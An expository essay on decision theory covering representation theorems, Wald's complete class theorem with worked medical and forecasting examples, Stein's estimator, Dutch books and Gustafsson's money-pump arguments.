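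Allais's choices violate independence even when everybody knows the odds. Ellsberg's raise a different problem, since they suggest that a person's uncertainty may not take the form of a single probability function. In the multiple-priors model of Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, the agent has a set of probability functions and judges each act by its lowest expected utility over the set. If winning has utility 1, losing has utility 0, and the probability of black can be anything from 0 to 2/3, the lowest values are 1/3 for 1A, 0 for 1B, 1/3 for 2A and 2/3 for 2B. The agent therefore chooses 1A and 2B, which is the common pattern. These preferences are complete and transitive.

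### Whether the probabilities are beliefs

Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, deny that a theorem of this kind can justify reading P as a description of what the agent believes. They note that a bank machine can be represented as a human teller with a tireless work ethic without being one. They also imagine that Sherlock Holmes, an expected-utility maximizer, suffers a blow to the head that gives him the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. Holmes now wants to put Irene Adler in danger and is confident that a certain action would do it, yet he still prefers the action that keeps her safe. Because the theorem depends only on his preferences, it still assigns him his old beliefs.

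A defender could reply that such a mind is impossible, but Meacham and Weisberg argue that this would be a further assumption, and they doubt that any version of it will work. If the assumption is an empirical claim that the representation matches people's beliefs, experiments count against it, since they show that people regularly violate the postulates. Restricting the claim to agents who satisfy the postulates avoids this conflict but leaves no evidence for the claim. If the assumption is instead a definition of "belief" and "utility", every agent that has beliefs and utilities automatically maximizes expected utility, so advice to do so is empty.

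P is unique only among *probability* functions, so its uniqueness does not help. Suppose an agent's degree of belief in an event is 1/(1 − p) − 2, where p is the probability that Savage's construction assigns. The agent then has degree of belief −1 in an impossible event, 0 in a fair coin landing heads, and 2 in an event with p = 0.75. These numbers rank events exactly as p does, but they break the laws of probability. If the agent combines them with utilities by a suitably different rule, it makes the same choices as an expected-utility maximizer. The philosopher Lyle Zynda drew attention to such alternatives in 2000.

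Zynda responded that only what all these representations share is real. An agent may really find A more likely than B, but "twice as likely" reflects our choice of scale. Meacham and Weisberg object that this gives up too much, because we could no longer explain people's behaviour by how *much* more likely they find one event than another, or compare one person's confidence with someone else's. The philosopher David Christensen proposed replacing the missing psychological link with a norm that a person who is more confident of B than of A *ought* to prefer staking a prize on B. This connects belief to preference without assuming that people always follow the norm. But the strange degrees of belief above rank events in the same order as the probabilities do, so they satisfy the norm too, and it does not show that beliefs ought to be probabilities.

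Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, would instead start with a probability function that people have reason to adopt because it brings their beliefs close to the truth, and derive norms for preference from it.

The most modest reply is to claim only that the agent acts *as if* it had these beliefs. Meacham and Weisberg think this makes the theorem pointless, because the claim merely restates the assumption that the preferences satisfy the postulates. That seems hasty, since it takes a long proof to show that the postulates amount to expected utility. The objection also doesn't affect the coherence argument, which concludes only that capable agents are *representable* as expected-utility maximizers. It does block the further step from the representation to a set of probabilities stored somewhere in the agent. Sunehag and Hutter (2011) avoid this step in *Axioms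 for Rational Reinforcement Learning*. They take numerical rewards as given, derive probabilities from an agent's decisions about bets, and call those probabilities "implicit" because the decision maker might be a dog or just a set of rules. A theorem about what an agent contains has to start from something else, such as the agent's performance, as Richens and colleagues do.

### When tastes depend on the state

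Even if an agent does have probabilistic beliefs and does maximize expected utility, Savage's construction can get its beliefs wrong. For simplicity, take two states. Suppose an agent gives each state probability 1/2, and let u₁ and u₂ be the utilities of an act's outcomes in the two states. The expected utility of the act is

½u₁ + ½u₂ = ⅔ × 0.75u₁ + ⅓ × 1.5u₂.

The right-hand side is the expected utility for an agent with probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3, whose utilities are 0.75u₁ in the first state and 1.5u₂ in the second. The two agents rank every act the same way. Preferences fix only the product of probability and utility in each state, so lowering one can always offset raising the other.

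A woman may be equally willing to bet on being healthy next year and on being ill because she thinks the two equally likely and would value money the same either way. But she might instead think that her chance of being ill is only 1/3 and that money would be worth twice as much to her if she were. No choice between bets can distinguish these cases. Savage's theorem gives a probability of 1/2 because it allows only representations in which an outcome has the same utility in every state. P3 and P4 do not rule out the second description, since they restrict her preferences, which are the same in both cases. Meacham and Weisberg add that using the theorem to show how people ought to think would imply that people ought to have utilities that do not depend on the state, which is implausible.

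The natural reply, as Savage gave about the picnic, is to treat having $100 while ill and having $100 while healthy as different outcomes, each of which can have its own utility. But the theorem then requires the woman to compare acts that give her "$100 while ill" in the state where she is healthy.

### Acts that nobody could perform

The omelet table raises the same problem. The man has three options, but Savage's theorem requires him to rank every function from states to outcomes. With six outcomes and two states, there are 36 such functions. One of them yields a six-egg omelet if the sixth egg is rotten and destroys the other five eggs if it is good. Another yields "five-egg omelet, and one good egg destroyed" in both states, even the one in which the sixth egg is rotten. The theorem needs acts like the second, because Savage defines a preference between two outcomes as a preference between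 acts that yield them in every state.

Savage thought it enough to ask people what they would do in an imaginary situation, but it is hard to say what anyone would do in a contradictory one. P6 adds to the demand by requiring infinitely many states. Cassese calls complete preferences over all the resulting functions "hardly plausible from a behavioural point of view". Cassese's own theorem needs far fewer acts, but it assumes a utility function for outcomes, which Savage derived. *Savage Revisited* (Shafer, 1986) treats an expected-utility analysis as an argument by analogy. The analysis compares a person's problem with that of a gambler in a pure game of chance, and the comparison may or may not be convincing.

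The large domain makes the probabilities unique. In Sunehag and Hutter's version, an agent must have an opinion on every possible bet before its decisions imply definite probabilities. An agent with one task can manage with less. For example, someone ordering a pizza may only need to believe that one company is more likely than another to deliver on time.

In the 1960s the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker avoided impossible acts by having the agent rank propositions. Acts, states and outcomes are all propositions in their theory, such as "I break the egg into a saucer" or "the egg is rotten", and the agent never has to rank a contradiction. The desirability V of a proposition X is an average over the ways it could be true, weighted by how probable each is if X is true:

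V(X) = P(S₁ | X)V(X and S₁) + … + P(Sₙ | X)V(X and Sₙ).

The weights can differ between acts, so the theory also covers cases in which the agent's act affects which state obtains.

A drawback of the Bolker–Jeffrey theorem is that the probabilities are usually no longer unique. Suppose that A and not-A each have probability 1/2, with desirabilities 1 and −1. If we multiply the probability of every proposition by 1 + 0.2V, where V is its desirability, and divide its desirability by the same factor, then A has probability 0.6 and desirability 0.83, and not-A has probability 0.4 and desirability −1.25. As long as no proposition originally had a desirability of −5 or less, the ranking of all propositions by desirability stays the same. The agent's preferences therefore do not even settle whether it finds A more likely than not-A. Preferences determine unique probabilities only if desirability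 has neither an upper nor a lower bound.

In *Constructive Decision Theory*, Blume, Easley and Halpern (2018) remove states and outcomes from the description of the problem. Their agent ranks simple programs, such as "if the stockbroker recommends IBM, buy 100 shares of IBM; otherwise buy 100 shares of Google." If these preferences satisfy the axioms, there are *some* states, outcomes, probabilities and utilities for which the agent maximizes expected utility. The theorem also allows incomparable acts, which Savage had guessed would prove "a blind alley". The representation then needs a set of probability functions and a set of utility functions, though often one of the sets can have a single member.

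Because the states are constructed to fit the preferences, the theorem also accommodates choices that look inconsistent. In an experiment by McNeil and colleagues, people chose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Radiation was chosen by 18 per cent of those told how many patients survived, and by 44 per cent of those given the same figures as deaths. Blume and colleagues can represent someone whose choice changes with the wording as an expected-utility maximizer, because their framework does not require the person to treat "90 of 100 live" and "10 of 100 die" as the same event. But the more freedom a theorist has in constructing the states, the less we learn about an agent's behaviour from knowing that the agent maximizes expected utility.

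## Wald's complete class theorem

Unlike Savage's theorem, Abraham Wald's complete class theorem starts from dominance, and it connects avoiding dominated strategies with acting on a prior. Wald (1947) proved a version for statistical procedures in *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions*. Classical statisticians are reluctant to use priors, and Rougier (2017) writes in *Statistical Decision Theory* that they narrow the choice of procedure by discarding obviously bad ones. Wald's theorem implies that, under suitable conditions, every procedure they keep could have been chosen by someone with a prior.

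### Rules, risks and priors

Suppose a doctor has to decide whether to treat a patient who may have an infection. A test is positive for 80 per cent of infected patients and 10 per cent of healthy ones. The loss is 10 for leaving an infection untreated, 2 for treating a healthy patient, and 0 for the other two outcomes.

In Wald's framework, the patient's condition is the state θ and the test result is the observation x. The problem specifies the probability of each observation in each state, P(x | θ). A decision rule δ assigns an action to every observation, possibly at random. The loss L(θ, a) is a number for each combination of a state and an action. The risk of a rule in a state is its expected loss there:

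R(θ, δ) = P(x₁ | θ)L(θ, δ(x₁)) + … + P(xₙ | θ)L(θ, δ(xₙ)).

The doctor has four rules that do not randomize:

| Rule | Risk if infected | Risk if healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Always treat | 0 | 2 |
| Treat if positive | 2 | 0.2 |
| Never treat | 10 | 0 |
| Treat if negative | 8 | 1.8 |

For example, the rule "treat if positive" misses 20 per cent of infections, and each miss carries a loss of 10, so the rule's risk is 2 if the patient is infected.

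One rule dominates another if its risk is lower in some state and higher in none. Here "treat if positive" dominates "treat if negative". A rule is admissible if no available rule dominates it, which is true of the other three. A class of rules is complete if, for every rule outside the class, some rule inside it is better in this sense. The class of all rules is trivially complete, so the aim is to find a smaller one. (Wald's 1947 result concerned "essentially complete" classes. For every rule outside such a class, some rule inside has no higher risk in any state.)

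So far the doctor has not needed a probability that the patient is infected. A prior π assigns a probability to each state, and the Bayes risk of a rule is its average risk across the states, weighted by those probabilities. A rule is Bayes-optimal for π if no available rule has a lower Bayes risk. If the prior probability of infection is p, "treat if positive" has a Bayes risk of 2p + 0.2(1 − p). It is Bayes-optimal when p is between 1/41 (about 2 per cent) and 9/19 (about 47 per cent). Below that range the doctor should never treat, and above it the doctor should always treat.

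As Rougier shows, the doctor can find a Bayes-optimal rule by taking each observation separately, updating the prior by Bayes' rule and choosing the action with the lowest expected loss. If p is 0.1, a positive test raises the probability of infection to 0.47. The expected loss is then 4.7 for doing nothing and about 1.1 for treating.

### The theorem and its proof

Suppose that there are finitely many states and that the agent can choose between rules at random. The theorem has two halves:

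- If a rule is Bayes-optimal for a prior that gives every state positive probability, it is admissible.
- If a rule is admissible, it is Bayes-optimal for some prior.

If there are also finitely many observations and actions, it follows that the Bayes-optimal rules form a complete class.

To prove the first half, suppose a rule dominated the Bayes-optimal one. It would have a lower risk in some state and a higher risk in none. Since the prior gives every state positive probability, it would also have a lower Bayes risk, which is impossible. The argument fails if the prior gives a state zero probability. For example, suppose one rule has risks of 1 and 0 in two states, another has risks of 1 and 1, and no rule has a risk below 1 in the first state. Both rules are optimal for an agent that is certain of the first state, although the first rule dominates the second.

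The second half uses geometry. With k states, each rule is a point in k-dimensional space whose coordinates are its risks in those states. If the agent chooses at random between two rules, the result is a point on the line segment between them. The set S of attainable points is therefore convex, meaning that it contains the line segment between any two of its points.

Take an admissible rule with risks r = (r₁, …, rₖ), and let Q be the set of points that would dominate it, whether or not any rule attains them. Q is also convex, and because the rule is admissible, Q and S have no point in common. By the separating hyperplane theorem, a flat surface (a line if k = 2, a plane if k = 3) can then divide them. In algebra, there are weights w₁ to wₖ, not all zero, such that for every q in Q and s in S,

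w₁q₁ + … + wₖqₖ ≤ w₁s₁ + … + wₖsₖ.

No weight can be negative, because Q contains points with any coordinate as low as we like, and a negative weight would then make the left-hand side arbitrarily large. We can therefore divide the weights by their sum to get a prior. Q also contains points as close to r as we like, so the inequality still holds with r in place of q. Hence no attainable point has a lower Bayes risk than r.

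### Two worlds and three options

*Complete Class* (2018), a forum post by the alignment researcher Abram Demski, illustrates the proof with payoffs instead of losses, so higher is better. Besides an obviously bad option, the agent can choose (2, 2), (1, 10) or (10, 1), where the two numbers are the payoffs in two possible worlds.

Neither of the other options dominates the first, (2, 2), but no prior makes it optimal. If the first world has probability p, the expected payoffs of (1, 10) and (10, 1) are 10 − 9p and 1 + 9p. These add up to 11, so at least one of them is 5.5 or more. By the theorem, something must dominate (2, 2). An even mixture of the other two does, with an expected payoff of 5.5 in each world, and so does any mixture of them that gives (1, 10) a probability from 1/9 to 8/9.

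The admissible rules are (1, 10), (10, 1) and their mixtures, which form a straight segment on a graph. At a point between the ends, the only possible separating line runs along the segment, so the even mixture is optimal only if p is 1/2. At an end point the separating line can tilt, so (1, 10) is optimal for every p up to 1/2. An agent's choice may therefore fit many priors.

Although (1, 10) is admissible and (2, 2) is not, (1, 10) does not dominate (2, 2). Rougier warns statisticians that an admissible rule need not dominate an inadmissible one. Learning that a rule is inadmissible is a reason to look for a rule that dominates it, but not to switch to an arbitrary Bayes-optimal rule.

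### When the prior can be positive everywhere

The prior in the second half of the theorem may give some states zero probability. Suppose a forecaster announces a number q between 0 and 1 as the chance of rain, and loses (1 − q)² if it rains and q² if it stays dry. Announcing 0 is admissible because it is the only announcement that loses nothing if it stays dry. If the prior probability of rain is p, the expected loss p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² is lowest at q = p. Announcing 0 is therefore Bayes-optimal only under the prior that gives rain zero probability.

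The problem disappears if the forecaster must choose from a finite list, such as 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. Announcing 0 is then optimal for any p up to 0.05. In general, if there are finitely many states and finitely many rules to mix, every admissible rule is Bayes-optimal for a prior that gives every state positive probability. Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser (2021), in *Admissibility is Bayes Optimality with Infinitesimals*, cite this as a classical result.

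One proof uses a 1953 theorem by Kenneth Arrow, Edward Barankin and David Blackwell. They showed that in any closed, bounded and convex set in finitely many dimensions, each admissible point is a limit of points that are optimal for positive weights. For instance, announcing 0 is the limit of announcing 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on, each of which is optimal for some positive chance of rain. With finitely many rules to mix, the attainable points form a polytope, a shape with finitely many flat faces. The points that are optimal for positive weights then fill whole faces, so a limit of such points is also optimal for positive weights. *Characterizing Pareto Optima* (Che, Kim and colleagues, 2020) gives this argument for the utilities of several people instead of the risks in several states, but the geometry is the same.

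Che and colleagues also show that the converse of the 1953 theorem fails in three or more dimensions, where another point may dominate the limit. They give an exact characterization for any closed convex set, which applies several sets of weights in turn. A point is admissible if and only if it is optimal under the first weights, then optimal under the second among the points that remain, and so on, with the last weights all positive. For the forecaster who announces 0, the first weights can be certainty of dry weather, and the second can be any positive prior, which breaks ties.

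Popular statements of Wald's theorem blur these conditions. Rougier claims that with finitely many states, a rule is admissible if and only if it is Bayes-optimal for some *positive* prior. Lecture notes from the University of Bath, also called *Statistical Decision Theory*, add only the condition that there are finitely many observations. Both statements are wrong for the forecaster, because the forecaster has infinitely many possible actions. Demski writes "if and only if" with "some prior", which fails in the other direction because a prior that gives a state zero probability can make a dominated rule optimal. He separately proves the correct version of that direction.

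### What the theorem takes for granted

Because the loss is a real number, the agent already has complete and transitive preferences within each state. The theorem therefore can't be used to show that preferences ought to be complete, as the philosopher Elliott Thornley has pointed out in a dispute covered later. The prior also depends on the scale of the losses, because probability and utility trade off as they do in Savage's theorem.

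Randomization matters as much, because without it nothing dominates (2, 2), even though no prior makes (2, 2) optimal. The even mixture is better only in *expected* payoff. In either world the agent ends up with 10 or 1, so half the time it gets less than the 2 it could have had for certain. If the numbers are dollars, a cautious agent may reasonably keep the 2. If they are von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, they already reflect its caution and the mixture is better, but the agent must then already satisfy independence when the probabilities are known. Wald's theorem therefore extends expected utility from known chances to unknown states rather than deriving it from dominance alone.

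The theorem also provides a prior for only one decision problem at a time. With Ellsberg's urn, many people prefer a bet on red to one on black, but prefer a bet on "black or yellow" to one on "red or yellow". No single prior fits both choices if the preferences are strict, yet each choice is admissible by itself. If both bets depend on the same draw, together they pay $100 whatever the colour, and so do the two bets these people turned down. A person who violates Savage's postulates in this way has therefore not chosen a dominated plan.

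### Infinitely many states

In most statistical problems the state is an unknown real number, and admissibility is less closely tied to priors. According to Duanmu and colleagues, some admissible rules are not Bayes-optimal for any prior unless we make strong assumptions of continuity and compactness (roughly, that limits of available rules are also available).

The standard example is estimating a number θ from one measurement x, whose error is normally distributed with variance 1. The loss is the squared error. The obvious estimate, x, is admissible. With a normal prior centred on 0 with variance v, the Bayes-optimal estimate is vx/(v + 1), which is closer to 0 than x is. As v grows, this estimate approaches x but never reaches it, and no other probability distribution over θ makes x optimal either. So the rule "estimate x" is a limit of Bayes-optimal rules. Statisticians also call it a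 *generalized* Bayes rule, because it is optimal for an "improper" prior, which spreads equal weight over the whole number line and so can't have a total weight of 1. With several measurements, the same is true of the sample mean.

Under some regularity conditions, every admissible rule is a limit of Bayes-optimal rules, as *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* (2016) explains. But a limit of Bayes-optimal rules may be inadmissible. The statistician Charles Stein demonstrated this in the 1950s with the example above, extended to several numbers. Suppose there are d unknown numbers, with one measurement of each, and the loss is the total squared error. Estimating each number by its own measurement has a risk of d, whatever the true values. The alternative is to multiply every measurement by

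1 − a/(x₁² + … + x_d²),

which usually shrinks them all towards 0. A short calculation gives the risk of this rule as

d − [2a(d − 2) − a²] × E[1/(x₁² + … + x_d²)],

where E stands for the expected value. If d is at least 3, the square bracket is positive for any a between 0 and 2(d − 2). The new rule then has a lower risk for *every* possible combination of true values, so the obvious estimate is inadmissible.

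If the measurements are 3, 1 and 2, their squares add up to 14, so with a = 1 the statistician multiplies each by 13/14 and gets about 2.79, 0.93 and 1.86. If the true values are all 0, the risk falls from 3 to 2. With ten numbers and a = 8, it falls from 10 to 2. The total risk falls even if the numbers are unrelated, but the expected error for one of them may increase. Rougier recalls the consternation the result caused, and notes that large areas of applied statistics still rely on the kind of estimate that Stein showed could be inadmissible.

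In 1955 Stein found a condition that, in sufficiently regular problems, a rule meets if and only if it is admissible. For every state θ and every positive number ε, there must be a prior that gives θ a positive probability π(θ) and under which the rule's Bayes risk is within ε × π(θ) of the minimum. No other rule can then be better by more than ε in state θ and no worse in the others, because its Bayes risk would be lower by more than ε × π(θ).

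Duanmu and colleagues avoid regularity conditions by enlarging the number system. They prove that a rule is admissible if and only if it is Bayes-optimal, among the ordinary rules, for a prior that gives every state a positive but possibly *infinitesimal* probability. This covers the forecaster who announces 0. If rain has an infinitesimal chance, announcing 0 has an infinitesimal expected loss, and every other ordinary announcement has a larger one.

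The theorem of Arrow, Barankin and Blackwell is also harder to extend to infinite dimensions. Daniilidis, De Bernardi and Miglierina (2024), in *ABB Theorems*, constructed a convex set in an infinite-dimensional space with an admissible point that is not close to any point optimal for positive weights.

### Demski's case for the theorem

Demski presents Wald's theorem as a better foundation for decision theory than money pumps or Dutch books. (A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent would accept individually but that together guarantee a loss.) Both kinds of argument show how an opponent could exploit an inconsistent agent, but the agent may never meet that opponent. Demski sees no purely consequentialist reason to make real decisions consistent with thought experiments. He also objects that the arguments treat belief as willingness to bet and preference as willingness to pay, whereas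 decision theory should relate beliefs to actions in general.

He grants that the arguments have practical uses. For example, someone with circular preferences between ice cream flavours might keep changing their mind and never get any ice cream.

Wald's theorem, by contrast, concerns the options that the agent has. An agent that has chosen (2, 2) would do better with the even mixture, whether or not anyone tries to exploit it. This is an advantage over betting arguments, though a smaller one for an agent with limited computing power, because finding and running a better rule may take more resources than the improvement is worth. When Rougier defines dominance, he assumes in a footnote that the two rules take about the same resources to compute.

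The theorem already assumes much of the probability and utility it would be used to justify. Demski sketches how to remove these assumptions. He avoids assuming probabilities for the observations by dividing the worlds more finely. For example, he splits a world in which the temperature is zero and the thermometer may be wrong into two worlds, one in which the thermometer reads zero and one in which it reads one. Each observation then has a probability of 0 or 1 in each world.

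To avoid assuming a numerical loss, he starts with an order of preference in each world and applies the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem there. He then treats the coins the agent flips to mix options as part of the world. He claims that independence follows from admissibility, because for any violation, there is a dominating option that undoes it. For the utilities, he uses a theorem by the mathematician Marcus Pivato about "separable" preferences, which doesn't require continuity but can produce infinite utilities.

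Admissibility probably cannot do this much. Once the coin toss is part of the world, Demski's example has four worlds. The even mixture pays 1 in two of them and 10 in the other two, so it no longer dominates a sure 2, and neither does any other option. But if the payoffs are utilities, the sure 2 is still not optimal for any prior, so a further principle has to exclude it. Separability is a candidate, since it normally means that a comparison between two options does not depend on the worlds in which they agree. That is very close to Savage's P2, which Savage could not defend by showing that violating it leads to a loss.

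Demski also points out that the coordinates in the proof need not be worlds. If they are people, an option is inadmissible when some alternative helps somebody and harms nobody. A group that avoids such options maximizes a weighted sum of its members' utilities, with weights given by the hyperplane. This result is very similar to a theorem about utilitarianism by the economist John Harsanyi. Demski hopes the analogy can explain how a collection of agent-like parts might act as one agent. He also calls the analogy a mathematical pun, because two things can be derived from the same kind of argument without being the same.

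### Which prior, and which worlds

Demski concedes that the prior Wald's theorem yields need not be sensible. Similarly, the weights Harsanyi's theorem gives people need not be fair. The doctor who never treats anybody follows an admissible rule, because it is optimal for a prior probability of infection below 1/41. If half the patients are infected, the results will be terrible, but no rule dominates this one, since every other rule sometimes treats a healthy patient. Ruling it out requires some standard for priors, such as agreement with past cases.

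A more serious objection is that the theorem excludes very little if the worlds are finely divided. Suppose we apply Demski's device to the doctor and count each combination of condition and test result as a separate world. The perverse rule "treat if negative" now has these losses:

| World | Treat if positive | Treat if negative | Example of a prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infected, test positive | 0 | 10 | 0.05 |
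| Infected, test negative | 10 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Healthy, test positive | 2 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Healthy, test negative | 0 | 2 | 0.25 |

"Treat if positive" no longer dominates "treat if negative", because it does worse in two of the worlds. With the prior in the last column, "treat if negative" is Bayes-optimal, with an expected loss of 1 against 3.4 for "treat if positive". A doctor with this prior believes that a positive result is a sign of health. The fixed accuracy of the test ruled out that belief in the original problem, so the dominance there depended largely on the probabilities that Demski removes.

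With worlds this fine, the theorem still excludes an action that is worse than some alternative in every world compatible with the observation. Adding stranger worlds removes even that restriction. For any rule, we can add, for each possible observation, a world in which somebody rewards the agent for taking only the action that the rule prescribes. Every other rule does worse in at least one of these worlds, so none dominates it. Wald's theorem therefore constrains behaviour only after somebody has settled which worlds are possible and how much loss each action incurs in them.

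## Money pumps and Dutch books

The representation theorems do not show that agents who violate their axioms lose anything by it, so philosophers have tried to show this by describing ways such agents could be exploited. The blog post *Is there a dynamic argument for expected utility maximisation?* sets out the usual argument, which adds a premise to von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. The premise is that people who violate an axiom are disposed to make a series of choices that is certain to leave them worse off than they could have been. Whether this premise is true depends on how an agent should choose when it faces several decisions in a row.

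### Dutch books

A Dutch book needs only one round of bets. Suppose a forecaster has a credence (degree of belief) of 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow, and also 0.6 that it will not. She treats these numbers as fair prices, so she will buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if it rains for 60 cents, and the same for a ticket that pays $1 if it stays dry. If a bookmaker sells her both tickets, she pays $1.20 and collects $1 whatever the weather, so she loses 20 cents. If both credences were 0.4, the bookmaker would instead buy both tickets from her for a total of 80 cents, and she would have to pay out $1. She avoids both losses only if her two credences add up to 1.

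The Dutch book theorem extends this to all the laws of probability. If an agent's prices violate them, some set of bets that she accepts at those prices will together lose her money whatever happens. For example, if two events A and B can't both occur, a ticket on each pays the same in total as a single ticket on "A or B". If the agent prices the pair differently from the single ticket, the bookmaker buys whichever is cheaper from her and sells her the other at the higher price.

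An agent whose prices obey the laws of probability cannot be made to take a sure loss. This is the converse theorem, and its proof is short when there are finitely many bets. Every bet at a fair price has an expected gain of zero by the agent's own probabilities, so any collection of them does too. A collection that lost in every case would have a negative expected gain. *On expected utility, part 4* mentions both results and adds that the converse seems to need some further conditions. The argument for probabilistic credences depends on the converse, because obeying the laws of probability would offer no protection if everybody were open to a sure loss.

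Both theorems constrain betting prices. They assume that the agent buys and sells at the same price, that an extra dollar is always worth the same to her, and that she judges each bet without regard to the bets she already holds. A more cautious forecaster might pay at most 40 cents for either ticket and sell neither for less than 60. No bookmaker can guarantee her a loss with these tickets, although her prices don't fit any single probability of rain. The theorems also don't constrain what she wants, so she could have coherent prices and still have cyclic preferences among jobs or holidays.

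### A cycle of three contracts

Philosophers use money pumps for preferences in general. *Money-Pump Arguments* opens with an example set in 1955, in which a dean has three contracts: a full professorship at $5,000 (A), an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) and an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). The new recruit prefers A to B and B to C, because each time the higher rank costs him only a little salary. But he prefers C to A, because the $1,000 difference matters more to him than rank. He starts with A, and the dean lets him exchange A for C, then C for B, then B for A, charging $20 each time. He ends up with his original contract and $60 less.

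The recruit loses because he considers each offer as if it were the last. Suppose that he knows all three offers in advance and, to keep things simple, that only the last one costs $20. Call the result of paying A⁻, which is contract A with $20 less. He still prefers A⁻ to B. He can now use backward induction, which means working out the last choice first:

1. At the third offer he would hold B and would pay to exchange it for A.
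2. At the second offer he would hold C. Accepting B would therefore lead to A⁻, and he prefers C, so he would refuse.
3. At the first offer he holds A. Accepting leads to C, which he prefers, so he accepts.

He ends up with C and has paid nothing. The simple pump therefore fails against anyone who sees the trades coming.

Gustafsson rebuilds it by moving the payment to the front. The recruit again starts with A and knows the whole series:

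| Offer | If he accepts | If he refuses |
|---|---|---|
| First | He pays $20 and keeps A (A⁻) | The dean makes the second offer |
| Second | He exchanges A for B | The dean makes the third offer |
| Third | He exchanges A for C | He keeps A |

At the third offer he would take C, since he prefers it to A. The second offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and he would take B. That makes the first offer a choice between A⁻ and B, so he pays the $20. He could have kept A for nothing by refusing all three offers.

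Backward induction normally assumes that people will choose rationally even after making a mistake, which is doubtful. The order of the offers also avoids this assumption, because every choice that backward induction recommends here ends the series. We need only assume that the recruit is rational, and trusts himself to be, as long as he has made no mistakes. If he could reach the third offer without a mistake, he would take C there. But he would have known this at the second offer, so refusing B would have been a mistake. Similarly, if he could reach the second offer without a mistake, he would take B, so refusing to pay at the first offer would have been a mistake. His only rational choice is therefore to pay at the first offer.

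Longer cycles work in the same way. Transitivity also rules out some patterns that are not full cycles, such as preferring A to B while finding B exactly as good as C, and C exactly as good as A. Gustafsson converts these into full cycles with three gambles on the same draw:

| Gamble | First result | Second result | Third result |
|---|---|---|---|
| G₁ | A | B | C |
| G₂ | B | C | A |
| G₃ | C | A | B |

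G₁ is better than G₂ if the first result comes up and as good otherwise, so the agent should prefer G₁. By the same reasoning, it should prefer G₂ to G₃, and G₃ to G₁. This argument covers every violation of transitivity only if the agent's preferences are complete. Gustafsson has a separate and more disputed money pump for completeness.

### The pump for independence

The independence axiom makes the value of a lottery an average of the values of its outcomes. *On The Independence Axiom*, a sceptical forum post, calls it the "fifth postulate" of decision theory, after the parallel postulate, which mathematicians long tried and failed to derive from Euclid's other postulates.

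Suppose a woman prefers a sure $1 million to an even chance of $3 million, because she doesn't want to risk getting nothing. She also prefers a 1/3 chance of $3 million to a 2/3 chance of $1 million, because she may get nothing either way and $3 million is the bigger prize. This violates independence, since each option in the second pair is a 2/3 chance of the corresponding option in the first.

She holds the 1/3 chance of $3 million, which runs in two stages. A draw gives her a 2/3 chance of going on to a coin toss, and she wins if the coin lands heads. An exploiter then sets up this tree:

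1. Before the draw, he offers to leave her alone for $1. If she pays, the lottery runs as it stands.
2. If she doesn't pay, the draw takes place. If she loses it, she gets nothing.
3. If she wins it, he offers her a sure $1 million in place of the coin toss.

If she reached the last step she would take the million. She therefore sees that refusing to pay amounts to a 2/3 chance of $1 million. She prefers the lottery she already has, even at a cost of $1, so she pays. Each combination of results below has a probability of 1/3:

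| Plan | Wins the draw, heads | Wins the draw, tails | Loses the draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | $3 million less $1 | −$1 | −$1 |
| Refuse to pay, then keep the coin toss | $3 million | Nothing | Nothing |
| Refuse to pay, then take the million | $1 million | $1 million | Nothing |

The first plan leaves her $1 poorer than the second in every column. She pays because she can't trust herself to carry out the second.

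Independence also rules out a milder pattern, in which someone prefers a sure $1 million to an even chance of $3 million but finds a 2/3 chance of $1 million and a 1/3 chance of $3 million equally good. This pump doesn't work against her directly, so Gustafsson reduces the $1 million prize by a dollar. She still prefers the sure prize to the even chance of $3 million, but she now finds the 2/3 chance of the smaller prize worse than the 1/3 chance of $3 million, so her preferences fit the first pattern. This extra step assumes transitivity and completeness.

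A second tree deals with Allais's choices, in which people prefer a sure $1 million (1A) to a gamble with a 1 per cent risk of nothing (1B), but prefer a small chance of $5 million (2B) to a slightly larger chance of $1 million (2A). Suppose such a person will get 2A if a coin lands heads and 1B if it lands tails. After the toss she would pay, say, $2 to exchange 2A for 2B, or 1B for 1A. Before the toss, she has a 5 per cent chance of $5 million, a 50 per cent chance of $1 million and a 45 per cent chance of nothing whether or not she will make these exchanges, but making them would leave her $2 poorer. Foreseeing this, she pays $1 before the toss to avoid the later offers. The same tree works against people who make Ellsberg's choices, because both corresponding coin gambles win half the time, whatever the urn contains.

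### Almost a pump for continuity

The agent described earlier violates continuity because it refuses to accept any chance of death for money. Suppose it holds a gamble that almost certainly pays $2 but carries a tiny chance of death. Gustafsson's exploiter offers to replace the gamble with a sure $1.50. The agent accepts, and it would give up the same 50 cents to remove any chance of death, however small.

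Gustafsson considers this arbitrarily close to exploitation, but the agent gets something it values for its 50 cents. It hasn't paid for anything it could have kept for free, and no plan open to it is better in every case. He therefore needs a new principle that forbids paying a fixed amount for an arbitrarily small change in the odds, which he admits may be less plausible than the principle behind the other pumps. Someone who thinks death is infinitely worse than losing money will reject the new principle.

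### What the pumps assume

Given one of these trees, the agent's preferences and backward induction, we can prove that the agent pays. To conclude that the preferences are irrational, Gustafsson needs several assumptions, most of which he states as numbered or named principles. One is that it is irrational to knowingly pay for what you could have kept for free. Another is that somebody who strictly prefers A to B will give up at least some tiny amount to get A. He also assumes that the agent's preferences stay the same throughout.

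The agent must know the whole decision tree in advance. Otherwise the exploiter might win simply by knowing more, and losing to a better-informed opponent need not be a sign of irrationality. However, few agents ever know every offer they will receive.

The most important assumption is what Gustafsson calls decision-tree separability: the rational choice at any point depends only on the parts of the tree that the agent can still reach. Earlier plans do not bind the agent, and options it has given up do not matter. This is why, in the tree for independence, the woman takes the million after winning the draw. At that point only her preference between a sure million and a coin toss matters, and she prefers the million.

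### Resolute choice

The philosopher Edward McClennen rejected this assumption. A resolute agent adopts a plan and then carries it out, even if it would have chosen differently without the plan. If they are resolute, the recruit refuses all three of the dean's offers and keeps his contract, and the woman keeps her coin toss and her dollar. Resolute choice blocks every pump that depends on the agent predicting it will abandon its best plan.

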